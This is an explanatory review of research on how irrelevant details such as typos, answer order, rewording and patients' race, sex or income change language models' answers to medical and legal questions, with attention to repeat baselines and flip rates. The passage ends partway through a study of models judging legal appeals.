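# When irrelevant details change a language model's answer: evidence on deployment in medicine, law and compliance

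## What does it mean for a model to rely on an irrelevant feature?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Hospitals use these models to draft answers to patients' messages, and law firms, banks and insurers use them for their own questions. For several years, researchers have reported that a model's answer can change when only irrelevant details of the question change, such as the spelling or the order of the answer choices.

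In one invented case, a 51-year-old woman with melanoma who started two immunotherapy drugs a month ago writes to her clinic about a rash on her arms and legs. She asks whether the treatment is causing it or whether she should worry about something else. A second version of her message differs only by a few stray letters, so that it ends "gshould I be concerned about somekthing else?" The model receives the same medical record with each version. It might answer the clean message by telling her to call the clinic, and the misspelt one by telling her to treat the rash at home. Those two replies are hypothetical, but changes of that sort occurred across the cases in *The Medium is the Message*, in which Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took the clean message from an existing collection of cancer cases and added the stray letters for an experiment on four models.

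The typos are an irrelevant feature, which is a part of the input that should not affect the answer by the standards of the task. Adding them on purpose while keeping the medical facts fixed is a perturbation. A model's sensitivity is how much its answers change under perturbation.

### Why the same input can give two answers

The typos may not have caused the change, because models often give different replies to an identical input. Any claim that a model relies on an irrelevant feature must first account for this variation.

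The text that goes into a model is called the prompt. In the melanoma case, it contains an instruction to act as an oncologist, then the record, then the message. The model handles text in small pieces called tokens, which average about 3.5 English characters for the Claude models, according to Anthropic's glossary. It builds its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, then picks one by a weighted random draw, called sampling, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes.

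A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. According to Real Python's *temperature*, the program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and at temperature 1 the one leading to "call the clinic" has a probability of 60% and the one leading to "treat it at home" has 40%. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes roughly 69 to 31, and at temperature 2 it becomes 55 to 45. At temperature 0 the model always takes the more likely token.

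In practice, a model's replies often vary even at temperature 0, which should make them repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that an open model produced 80 different texts when asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to tell about the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The replies differed because computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum. A server groups requests into larger or smaller batches depending on how busy it is, and the batch size changes that order. When the company rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies were identical. The rewritten routines were slower. In a separate speed test, the best repeatable version took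 42 seconds and the standard one took 26.

Differences that small can change which token is chosen only when two candidates are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on several kinds of chip and found it negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Close choices are therefore the ones most likely to change on a rerun. Some models also do not let users reduce the randomness. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that certain reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do not accept temperature 0, and that an early difference can grow over their long chain of steps. Users cannot set the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-5 either. When *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) gave GPT-5 the same 43 software requirements three times, the overall success rate stayed close to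 96%, but the number of valid results for ten of the requirements varied between runs.

A flip is a change in the substance of an answer between two versions of the same case. Going from "see a doctor" to "no need to see anyone" is a flip, but rewording "see a doctor this week" as "book an appointment in the next few days" is not. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer flips, and the repeat baseline is the flip rate when the identical input is run again. Suppose a hospital runs 100 messages twice, unchanged, and the advice flips in six. It then compares the clean messages with misspelt copies, and the advice flips in 13. The repeat baseline is 6% and the flip rate under perturbation is 13%. The difference of seven percentage points is the excess flip rate, which is the part that the typos can account for.

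Leaving out the baseline makes a model look more sensitive than it is. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) ran prompts repeatedly at temperature 0 and measured the share of distinct texts. For OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini, the share was about 24% on exact repeats and 57% when the researchers perturbed the input; for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, it was 9% and 27%. These figures include any difference in wording, so they can't be used as flip rates. But anyone who saw only the 57% would attribute all the variation to the perturbation, even though some also occurs on exact repeats. For this reason, Gourabathina and colleagues sampled each message at least three times and compared the changes under perturbation with the changes between repeats.

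Even a reliable excess flip rate does not show how the feature affects answers. The feature may shift them consistently in one direction, as when typos repeatedly move the advice towards home care. Or it may change them in no consistent direction, so that any other small edit would have had the same effect. "Rely on" fits the first case much better than the second. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret their results as general brittleness, and do not claim that a given change will reliably have a particular effect.

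### Five kinds of feature

The features that researchers have varied fall into five kinds.

| Kind | Examples of a perturbation |
|---|---|
| Formatting and typos | Extra spaces, all capitals, stray letters, a dash where a colon stood |
| Order of options or arguments | The right diagnosis moves from choice A to choice D; the defendant's case comes before the claimant's |
| Paraphrase and tone | "Does this treatment work?" becomes "This treatment works, right?"; a patient adds "I'm not sure" |
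| Names and social labels | A different first name; "he" for "she"; a stated occupation or nationality |
| Incidental facts | A remark about the weather in a question about a contract |

These categories overlap. For example, replacing every full stop with an exclamation mark changes the punctuation, but it also makes the text sound alarmed to most readers. The categories are useful mainly because they call for different remedies. A deployer, meaning the organisation that puts a model to work, can fix the order of choices in its own template but can't control how patients spell.

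All five occur in ordinary use, such as when a patient writes a message. Deliberate attacks, in which someone searches for an input that makes a model misbehave, are a separate subject.

Much of the early measurement was of formatting and option order. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested ten randomly chosen, plausible formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The formats differed in capital letters, spacing and the marks that separate a label such as "Answer" from what follows. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Larger models still showed gaps, as did models with extra training in following instructions. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least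 two points under one format, switching formats gave the other model a lead of at least two points about 14% of the time.

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, the early reference on option order, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five sets of questions. On professional law, GPT-4 scored 66.1% with the choices in their original order, 53.4% with the least favourable orders and 78.2% with the most favourable. Across all the sets and both models, the gap between the least and most favourable orders ran from about 13 to about 75 points. The researchers chose these orders knowing the right answers, so the gap shows the most that reordering can do, and a random shuffle would move a score far less. They conjectured that an answer flips when a model is undecided between its top two or three choices and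 their position determines which it picks. In support, they found that the gap widened as the error rate rose, and that InstructGPT also flipped on more than 60% of the questions on which GPT-4 flipped.

The models in both papers are now several generations old, and some of the sensitivity that early studies reported came from how the answers were scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared the usual mechanical scoring, which can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form, with scoring by a language model that grades answers by their meaning. They gave Google's Gemma-2 a set of science questions with twelve different wordings of the instructions. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the wordings was 28 points with mechanical scoring and half a point with the model grader.

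That is a large correction, but it applies to averages. Human annotators also checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the science questions. On 43 of them, the answers were right under all twelve wordings or wrong under all twelve. On the other seven, some wordings produced right answers and others produced wrong ones. Across all six question sets, which covered two models between them, 27% of questions had mixed results like these. Hua and colleagues present these figures as evidence of stability, which they are for a benchmark score, but they are less reassuring for a person who asks only one question.

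### Who decides that a feature is irrelevant?

Nothing in a text is irrelevant in itself. The standards of the task make it so, and people can dispute those standards.

A patient's sex matters to a question about ovarian or prostate cancer but seems to have no bearing on one about a sprained wrist. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore removed the cases in which swapping or deleting the patient's sex would change the appropriate care, which cut one of their collections from 100 cases to 61 and another from 175 to 147. This filtering takes judgment. One sample question in the paper comes from a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters who asks when she would need a drug to prevent strokes. A score that many cardiologists have used for that decision adds a point for being female, so a model that changed its answer when "female" became "male" might be following the score. A model that never responded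 to sex would give bad medical advice on some questions, so the aim cannot be zero sensitivity in every case.

It is harder to decide whether tone is irrelevant. To imitate patients with health anxiety, the same researchers added hedges, so that the woman with melanoma now says she thinks she has a rash but is not sure. This could be only a change of style, or she could be reporting weaker evidence of a rash or showing that she is anxious, which a doctor might want to know. Opinions in a prompt raise a similar difficulty. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell when the prompt contained someone else's opinion in assertive terms, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to both the tone and the claimed expertise of the person giving it. It is often sensible to defer to a confident specialist, but deferring to one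 who is wrong is a medical error, whether or not the opinion is called an irrelevant feature.

Changing a case's format can also change its content. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) gave clinicians and models the same cases in altered forms, some as summaries and some as conversations, and acknowledged that these forms may hide or play down clinical information. The clinicians recommended more self-care and fewer resources when they read the cases in these forms. Clinicians may be sensitive to format as well, or the summaries may have lost relevant information, in which case the change in advice was not a fault. A test can show sensitivity to an irrelevant feature only if the relevant facts stay fixed.

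The law can also make a feature irrelevant even when it is informative. Sex helps predict car-insurance claims, for example, but insurers in the European Union may not use it to set premiums. This changes what counts as success in a test, because ignoring a forbidden but informative feature may make a model's predictions slightly worse, whereas ignoring an uninformative one does not reduce accuracy. The model's accuracy score also will not show whether it complied with the law.

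### Three arguments against deployment

People who cite sensitivity as a reason not to deploy a model tend to conflate three arguments that rest on different premises and need different evidence.

One argument concerns unequal treatment. Its moral premise is that people whose cases are alike in every relevant respect should get the same answer, and its factual premise is that the model gives them different answers because of an irrelevant feature. A conclusion about deployment also requires the premise that the inequality is serious enough to outweigh the model's benefits. Gourabathina and colleagues used typos and stray spaces to represent patients with limited English or little skill with technology. If the model advises people to stay at home more often when their messages are misspelt, those patients get less care for the same illness. The argument doesn't require anyone to be harmed,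 because the treatment would be unequal even if both answers were medically defensible.

Showing that a model's reliance on an irrelevant feature disadvantages a group first requires counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs identical except for that feature. The answers must change more often between paired inputs than when the same input is repeated, and this excess flip rate must run against the group. We also need some assurance that people in the group really write that way. The typos in the experiment were random letters at 3% of positions, and someone writing in a second language makes other mistakes. If repeating the same input changes the answer 6% of the time, two patients who send identical messages will sometimes get different advice. This chance variation disadvantages no particular group, but it still violates the principle that like cases should be treated alike. The excess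 flip rate is therefore the relevant measure for people who object to group disadvantage, while those who object to arbitrariness must also count the 6% baseline. Both need to know how consistently doctors, judges and clerks treat like cases, since they would be doing the work instead.

Deployers and regulators approve a model partly because it has passed some test. The argument from test validity, which makes no claim about any patient, is that a pass is good evidence of competence only if the model would also have passed the same questions in other words. Otherwise, the pass shows only that the model can handle one wording. The classic support for this argument is the reversed rankings that Sclar and colleagues found, and the classic reply is the rescoring by Hua and colleagues. Settling the question for a given model would require scores across many wordings, a scoring method that recognises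 a right answer in any form, and a check on whether the pass mark falls inside the range of scores. A deployer that sends every question through one fixed template can answer part of the objection by testing that template, but this would not cover features that users introduce. Testing more wordings of an exam would also not address a broader complaint from Gourabathina, quoted in MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, that developers often train and test models on medical exam questions and people then use them for quite different work, such as judging how severe a case is.

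The remaining argument is that sensitive models will fail more often in use. This prediction assumes that the perturbations in the test resemble the variation in real inputs, and that a fair share of the flips are harmful flips, where the model switches to a wrong answer that could injure someone, such as advising home care when a patient needs a doctor. It also assumes that no nurse, lawyer or second check catches the error before it does damage. Any of these assumptions could be false even if the laboratory result is correct.

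The crucial evidence is predictive validity, the degree to which a test score predicts performance in actual use. Establishing it would require measuring the sensitivity of several models before deployment, counting their failures in use, and checking whether the more sensitive models failed more often. The models would need to have similar accuracy, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that sensitivity rose with the error rate. A sensitive model may therefore fail more often simply because it is less accurate overall, which an ordinary accuracy test would also have shown.

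## How much do medical answers change when the clinical facts do not?

The misspelt melanoma message was one of about 200 that Gourabathina and colleagues altered and gave to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4, two versions of Meta's Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. The Llama versions have 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and Palmyra-Med has 20 billion. Some of the messages come from OncQA, a collection for which GPT-4 generated summaries of cancer patients. The rest are health questions that people posted on the Reddit forum r/AskaDocs.

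The researchers made nine altered copies of each message. Five came from find-and-replace rules that added stray letters, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or put the text in all capitals or all lower case. The smaller Llama model wrote the other four, which swapped the patient's sex, removed mentions of it, added hedges, or made the language more colourful, as a dramatic patient might.

They then asked three yes-or-no questions about every reply: whether it told the patient to manage the problem at home, whether it told the patient to see a clinician, and whether it called for a clinical resource, such as a test. The smaller Llama model also served as the automatic grader that answered these questions. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers subtracted the repeat baseline from their results, so the total share of messages whose advice changed was higher than the figures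 they reported.

### Typing, tone and advice to stay at home

Averaged over the four models, the perturbations changed the advice about managing at home by 7.3 percentage points more than repeating the same prompt did. The difference was 2.8 points for advice about seeing a clinician and 3.2 points for advice about resources. The table gives the home-care results in points above this repeat baseline.

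| Perturbation | Any change in home-care advice | Change towards staying at home | Wrong change towards staying at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hedges | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Sex swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Sex removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Stray letters | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
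| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Reported average | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

A change counts as wrong if it contradicts a clinician's answer to the same message. Clinicians had answered 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts. The last column covers only those, so it sometimes exceeds the column before it. For a clinic that received 1,000 messages like these, an increase of 4.1 points would mean about 41 more patients wrongly advised to look after themselves, before any nurse or doctor checked the reply.

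The perturbations differ in direction as well as size. Typing everything in lower case changed the home-care advice by 6.0 points, and 5.2 of those were towards staying at home. Typos, in the form of stray letters, changed it by 7.0 points, but advice to stay at home rose by only 1.0 point, which is within the margin of error. If both columns count over the same cases, most of the extra changes after typos went towards more care. This weakens the argument that patients with limited English, whom the typos represented, would get less care. Typos did make wrong advice to stay at home more common, but the increase was less than half the average for the nine perturbations.

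Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so if wrong advice to stay at home became more common, some other error must have become rarer, presumably sending people to a clinic needlessly. An accuracy score counts the two errors equally, although a missed infection usually harms a patient far more than an unnecessary appointment.

The largest effect, 12.9 points for colourful language, is also the least certain. A small model rewrote the messages and made the cancer ones about 15% longer, so it may have added something that a doctor would take into account. The researchers checked its output by hand, but they list the model-written perturbations among the study's limitations. Five perturbations used find-and-replace rules, which cannot add a symptom. Their effects, between 5.4 and 7.0 points, are a safer estimate.

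The automatic grader is another weakness. A model may answer a distressed patient in a more soothing tone, and a small grader could mistake that reassurance for advice to stay at home. Such errors would not cancel out against the repeat baseline, as random misreadings largely would. The models are also old, with GPT-4 dating from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024. Studies of reworded questions, pathology images and triage published in 2026 mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier.

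The researchers also compared male and female patients. Under most perturbations, the models changed their advice about seeing a clinician more often for women than for men. They also switched more often to advising women not to go, including when clinicians thought they should. Advice about managing at home varied more for men, even between identical runs, but the models more often wrongly told women to stay at home. When the text contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

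These comparisons involve different people with different complaints. If the women's messages described more borderline cases, their advice would change more often whatever effect their sex had on the models. The sex-swapped copies are counterfactual pairs, but they turn men into women as well as women into men. Their average of 7.8 points therefore shows that the models are sensitive to sex, but not which sex is worse off. When the researchers removed the patient's sex and asked each model to guess it, they still found similar gaps between the patients the model took for men and those it took for women.

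A separate test asked the same four models to diagnose 1,333 cases, mostly from US medical licensing exam questions. A simulated patient gave the details in conversation. The researchers left out the hedged and colourful versions because clinicians, not patients, had written the cases. Under the other seven perturbations, diagnostic accuracy fell by 7.6 points in multi-turn conversations, 6.9 in single-turn ones, 7.2 when the model received a summary of the conversation and 7.5 when it read the whole case instead. Conversation therefore made little difference, although Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that it amplifies the problem. The change of task is a more likely explanation, since there are far more ways to get a diagnosis wrong than a yes-or-no question about staying at home.

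### Moving the answer choices

In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma, Google's open medical model, on 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They reordered the four choices in four ways without changing the questions, and reported that the model changed its answer 59.1% of the time on average. The rate was 36.1% when only wrong choices were swapped and 72.9% when every choice shifted by one position. These figures appear to come from the smaller version of MedGemma, which has 4 billion parameters.

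A model that guessed at random among four choices would change its answer 75% of the time. The 59.1% flip rate looks close to that, but the comparison depends on whether the researchers counted changes in the letter chosen or in the content of the answer. Suppose a model knows the answer is the vagus nerve and always picks it. If every choice moves along by one position, the model's flip rate is 100% counted by letter and 0% counted by content. A model that always answers B would get the opposite results. If the choices are shuffled at random instead, counting by letter gives the model that always picks the vagus nerve a flip rate of 75%, the same as the guesser's.

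*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* does not state whether it counts a flip when the chosen letter changes or when the content of the chosen answer changes, but its worked example suggests that it counts changes in content. The model had to identify which artery in the nose is not a branch of the external carotid. It correctly chose the anterior ethmoidal artery, which was option B. After a shuffle moved that artery to option A, the model chose B again and was wrong. The paper presents this as a flip, although the letter stayed the same.

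When the researchers rotated the choices, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 20.2% and 21.9%, which is worse than guessing. Yet in a separate voting test, they translated each answer back to the original choice, and accuracy under each order averaged 45.1%. The simplest explanation is that the order experiment compared the new answer letters with the original ones without translating them. The mildest reordering also fits this explanation. It left the right choice in place, and accuracy did not change, but 36.1% of answers did. The model had been wrong on 52.4% of the questions. If two of the three wrong choices swapped places, a model that kept picking the same choices would change its letter on two thirds of those questions, or about 35% of all questions.

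The 59.1% therefore probably overstates how often MedGemma changed the substance of its answer. The order of the options still seems to affect its answers, because average agreement between orders in the voting test was only 70%. Sadanandan and Behzadan have released the study's code, which anyone citing the 59.1% against a medical model should check first.

In the same study, asking MedGemma to think step by step lowered its accuracy by 5.7 points compared with asking for the answer directly. Of the 4,183 answers, 1,262 switched between right and wrong, 750 of them for the worse. In a question about an acute attack of gout, the model's answer changed from colchicine to allopurinol, which Sadanandan and Behzadan describe as contraindicated during an attack. The scoring may have produced some of these changes, because a program took the first valid letter it found in each reply, and a reply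 that goes through the choices in order starts with A. Allopurinol was choice A in the gout question, so that change may be one of them.

### New words for the same case

Rewording a question can change its meaning, and Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues took unusual care to prevent this in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026). They had GPT-4o-mini reword 200 medical questions in ten ways each, such as by spelling out abbreviations, putting clinical terms into everyday language or asking the question from another angle. Three programs then tested whether the original and the rewording each implied the other, and two of the three had to agree. Two language models and a clinician reviewed the rewordings that passed, which left 1,761. The answer choices stayed in the same order. The researchers read each answer from the model's token probabilities, which avoids random sampling,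 so the repeat baseline should be close to zero.

In a test of 16 open models with between 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, on average between 7% and 17% of the rewordings of a question changed the answer. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each had the lowest rate on one of the two question sets, while Qwen2.5 3B and its medical version had the highest. Extra medical training made no consistent difference. Asking the question from another angle caused the most changes. Switching to everyday language also caused many, but spelling out abbreviations caused few.

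Each question had about nine rewordings. For between 15% and 37% of questions, depending on the model and the question set, at least one rewording turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. If flips were spread evenly across all questions, a rate of 12% per rewording would give about two thirds of the questions at least one flip. The observed figures are much lower, partly because they exclude changes from one wrong answer to another. They also suggest that flips cluster on a minority of questions, which would happen if models flip mainly when no answer is clearly the most likely.

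Qwen2.5 1.5B was the least sensitive model on this measure, at 15% on the harder question set, but it answered only 29% of those questions correctly. A biomedical version of Qwen3 8B was the most sensitive, at 37%, and also the most accurate of the 16 models, at 72%. Sensitivity therefore does not always rise with the error rate, although it did in the earlier option-order experiments on GPT-4 and InstructGPT. Stability alone is not a reason to deploy a model, because a weak model can be stable by giving the same wrong answer to every version of a question.

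Compressing a model can also affect how stable its answers are. Alkaeed and colleagues stored the models' parameters with only four bits each to save memory, as a hospital with modest computers might. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 3% of the rewordings in the easier set at full precision and on 7% after compression. Most of the other models they checked in both forms showed smaller differences, and a few were slightly steadier after compression.

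Answers can also change without any loss of accuracy. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, tested four models on multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tumours: SlideChat (which specialises in such slides), the general image models Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, and a text-only Qwen3. Paraphrasing the questions did not detectably change the accuracy of any model, but between 8% and 23% of answers changed. The study did not subtract the rate at which answers change when the same question is simply repeated. Even SlideChat, the most consistent model, changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence framing the question varied.

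Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, and a new wording turns eight right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right. Its accuracy is still 75%, although 16 answers have changed. A hospital ranking models by average accuracy can reasonably ignore these changes, but they matter to a pathologist asking about one patient's tumour, because better answers about other patients don't help that patient.

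Zhang and colleagues also removed the slides, and SlideChat's accuracy fell only from 74.8% to 74.4%. Giving it the wrong patient's slide made no detectable difference either. The language model SlideChat is built on scored 43.5% without slides. The researchers infer that SlideChat had learned patterns in its training questions that let it answer without using the slides. This is a more serious fault than sensitivity to wording, and a test that varied only irrelevant features would miss it, because a model that ignored every slide could pass. Tests of medical models therefore also need to change the relevant facts and check that the answers change with them.

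### Race, sex, income and housing

Answers that change with a patient's social label, such as race, are the most directly relevant to the argument from unequal treatment. Researchers have reported such changes in older models. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, describes one experiment in which GPT-3.5-turbo predicted a death rate of 56.5% for white patients and 62.3% for Black patients. But death rates may really differ between groups, so a difference in predicted death rates is harder to interpret than a difference in the care a model recommends for the same illness.

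Mahmud Omar and colleagues studied the care that language models recommend in a paper published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave each of 1,000 emergency cases 32 different patient backgrounds while keeping the clinical details identical, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an account from Mount Sinai, the lead institution. Nine models, including GPT-4o, produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended advanced tests such as CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income patients. *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco, adds that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations much more often for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, even without a clinical need.

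Mount Sinai writes that the models "occasionally" altered their decisions, while UCSF writes that the recommendations "often" changed. The number of outputs does not settle how common the changes were. There were about six for every combination of case, background and model, and across the full sample even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The evidence that the changes had a consistent direction is therefore stronger than the evidence that they had a large effect on any one patient.

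Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, report how large these changes are in triage, in which emergency staff rank patients by urgency. The study used a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Starting from real hospital records, they wrote 12 versions of each patient, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. They ran the resulting 2,280 versions at temperature 0 on seven models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini (a reasoning model); Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku; Meta's Llama 3.1 70B; and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

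The widest gap for GPT-4o-mini was between Native Hawaiian women, with an average triage level of 2.38, and white men, with 3.05. Lee and colleagues call this nearly a full level, though it is closer to two thirds of one. For Llama 3.1 70B, race had a statistically significant effect, but the highest and lowest group averages differed by only 0.06 of a level, equivalent to moving about six patients in 100 by one level. Lee and colleagues also state that every model showed a significant bias, but their results show no significant effect of sex, race or their combination for o3-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

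These differences run against the usual pattern of disadvantage in health care. GPT-4o-mini and both Claude 3 models gave White men the lowest or nearly the lowest priority, and the Claude models tended to favour Native Hawaiian, Hispanic and Black patients. Omar and colleagues likewise found that models recommended more urgent care for patients labelled as Black. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they could not test this. Favoured patients benefit when they move up a triage queue, although others then wait longer. They are harmed if they receive an unnecessary invasive procedure.

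Lee and colleagues did not subtract a repeat baseline, but their main result depends less on one. Random variation would raise and lower the results for all patient groups alike, so it is unlikely to produce a significant difference in one direction.

The study also found that GPT-4o triaged patients more accurately than older machine-learning programs when those programs were tested at a new hospital. Researchers trained the older programs on records from one Korean hospital and tested them at another, where the best assigned the right triage level to 48.4% of patients. GPT-4o got 52.0% right with no examples and 71.8% when the prompt included 40 similar past cases. One of the older programs, XGBoost, underrated the urgency of 57% of patients at the second hospital, compared with 18% for GPT-4o with examples. On the American records, where training and test patients came from the same source,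 the best older program got 67.9% right and GPT-4o with examples got 67.8%. A language model can therefore be more accurate than older programs at a new hospital and still respond to a patient's race. Lee and colleagues did not test whether race and sex affected the older programs, so the study does not show whether switching to one of them would make triage fairer.

Chinese models are sensitive to social labels too. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, gave 19 cases to Qwen-turbo, Ernie-lite-8k and Baichuan2-turbo. They made 32 versions of each case by varying the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance, and ran each version 25 times on each model. In 11 of the 19 cases, at least one label significantly changed how high the models ranked the diagnosis that experts considered most likely. Sex had a significant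 effect in eight cases, ethnicity in seven, income in five, education in three and insurance in two.

A diagnosis can slip slightly in the average ranking without changing what a doctor would do, so the 11 of 19 is not a flip rate. Insured patients got better rankings, but the changes otherwise favoured no group consistently. The models' advice about what to do next was more one-sided. They more often suggested referring patients elsewhere when the patients belonged to an ethnic minority, had a low income or lacked insurance, and more often recommended pain medication for men.

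### Which changes could a guideline justify?

A changed answer is not always a mistake, because some social facts are relevant to care. Lee and colleagues assumed that race and sex should not affect a patient's triage level, because the guideline they used for their American patients, the Emergency Severity Index, has no explicit rules based on either. But they acknowledged that sex may sometimes justify a different decision. For example, a doctor might reasonably consider pregnancy when a young woman has abdominal pain.

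That defence does not fit the results. Claude 3 Sonnet rated Hispanic women 0.38 of a level more urgent than Hispanic men with the same symptoms, but white women only about 0.10 of a level more urgent than white men. A medical reason for treating women as more urgent would apply to both groups. The differences by race alone are even harder to defend, because nothing in the guideline justifies seeing a white patient later than a Native Hawaiian one with the same complaint and vital signs.

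Some of the differences that Omar and colleagues found may also be justified. A homeless patient cannot follow advice to rest at home, so sending them to a clinic may be good practice, but homelessness is not a comparable reason for an invasive procedure. Income can limit what a patient can afford, but it does not change whether a head injury needs a scan. If the scan is missing from the model's answer with no explanation, the patient loses the chance to discuss the cost. Mental health evaluations are harder to judge. If depression is more common in a group, asking about it may be sensible, but that would not justify an evaluation for someone with an unrelated physical complaint. UCSF notes that the differences overall did not match what doctors would recommend.

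Liu and colleagues chose complaints such as headache, cough and chest pain because these have little connection with a patient's social position, so the changes in the ranking of diagnoses are hard to defend. Referring an uninsured patient elsewhere could reflect where that person can afford treatment, a practical rather than clinical consideration, but Liu and colleagues see it as a possible refusal to treat.

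Researchers can more easily separate justified from unjustified changes if they settle the right answer before varying the patient's details. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health product this way. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added examination and test results. Clinicians, supported by 85 guideline citations, assigned every case to one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. The experiment then varied the patient's race and sex, barriers to getting care, and details that might anchor the model on a particular judgment. Setting the right answer in advance matters for barriers to care because a lack of transport does not make chest pain less urgent, but it may change what a sensible adviser tells the patient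 to do.

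## How stable are answers to legal questions?

Clinicians could settle how urgent each ChatGPT Health scenario was before anyone varied the patient's details, but lawyers can fix the right answer in advance for only some questions. Researchers have given language models three legal tasks that differ in this respect. The first is deciding which party should win a dispute, and a hard appeal may have no agreed answer. The second is saying what a text ordinarily means, such as whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy includes installing a trampoline, which a survey of ordinary speakers can help answer. The third is applying a statute to facts, such as choosing which articles of a criminal code a defendant broke, and the statute itself lists many of the facts that matter.

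### Deciding a dispute

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, drew 500 questions from real cases, each with two parties, the facts and the competing arguments. They ran each question more than once with identical text at temperature 0. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes gave different winners for the same question.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested what happens when the parties swap places. They used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Another 20 model configurations, some of them the same model set to reason more or less, acted as judges. Each judge received a summary of the facts,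 the legal question and one argument per side, and named a winner.

For the order test, the researchers reran the trials in which GPT-4o had argued one side and GPT-5.1 the other, with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the configuration. The table shows eight of the 20 configurations.

| Model acting as judge | Winner changed on reversal | Runs won by the party listed first | Runs giving the model's usual answer, with no arguments |
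|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11% | 51% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 14% | 53% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18% | 44% | 97% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 24% | 57% | 88% |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking | 26% | 41% | 94% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 35% | 88% |
| Magistral Small | 38% | 41% | 71% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 51% | 72% |

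The percentages are consistent with about 116 pairs of runs per configuration, all from the same 15 cases, so a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence of a real difference.

Suttle and Lillis use the last column to check for ordinary instability, and they conclude that in almost every configuration, reversing the order changes more answers than that instability would. The column is an imperfect baseline for repeated runs, partly because it shows how often a run matches the model's usual answer, whereas a flip rate shows how often two runs disagree. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 92% of the time in every case. Two runs disagree when exactly one of them departs from that answer, which happens 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 of the time, or about 15%. If the departures are concentrated in a few cases, the rate could be as low as 8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11% on reversal falls inside that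 range, so its results show no clear effect of order. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives a baseline of 3% to 6%, well below its 18% on reversal.

The baseline runs also left out the arguments, which could change how much a model's answers vary on identical repeats. Good arguments for both sides might bring the model closer to an even split and make its answers vary more, while one strong argument might make them vary less. Running the same prompts twice, with the same arguments in the same order, would have shown which happened.

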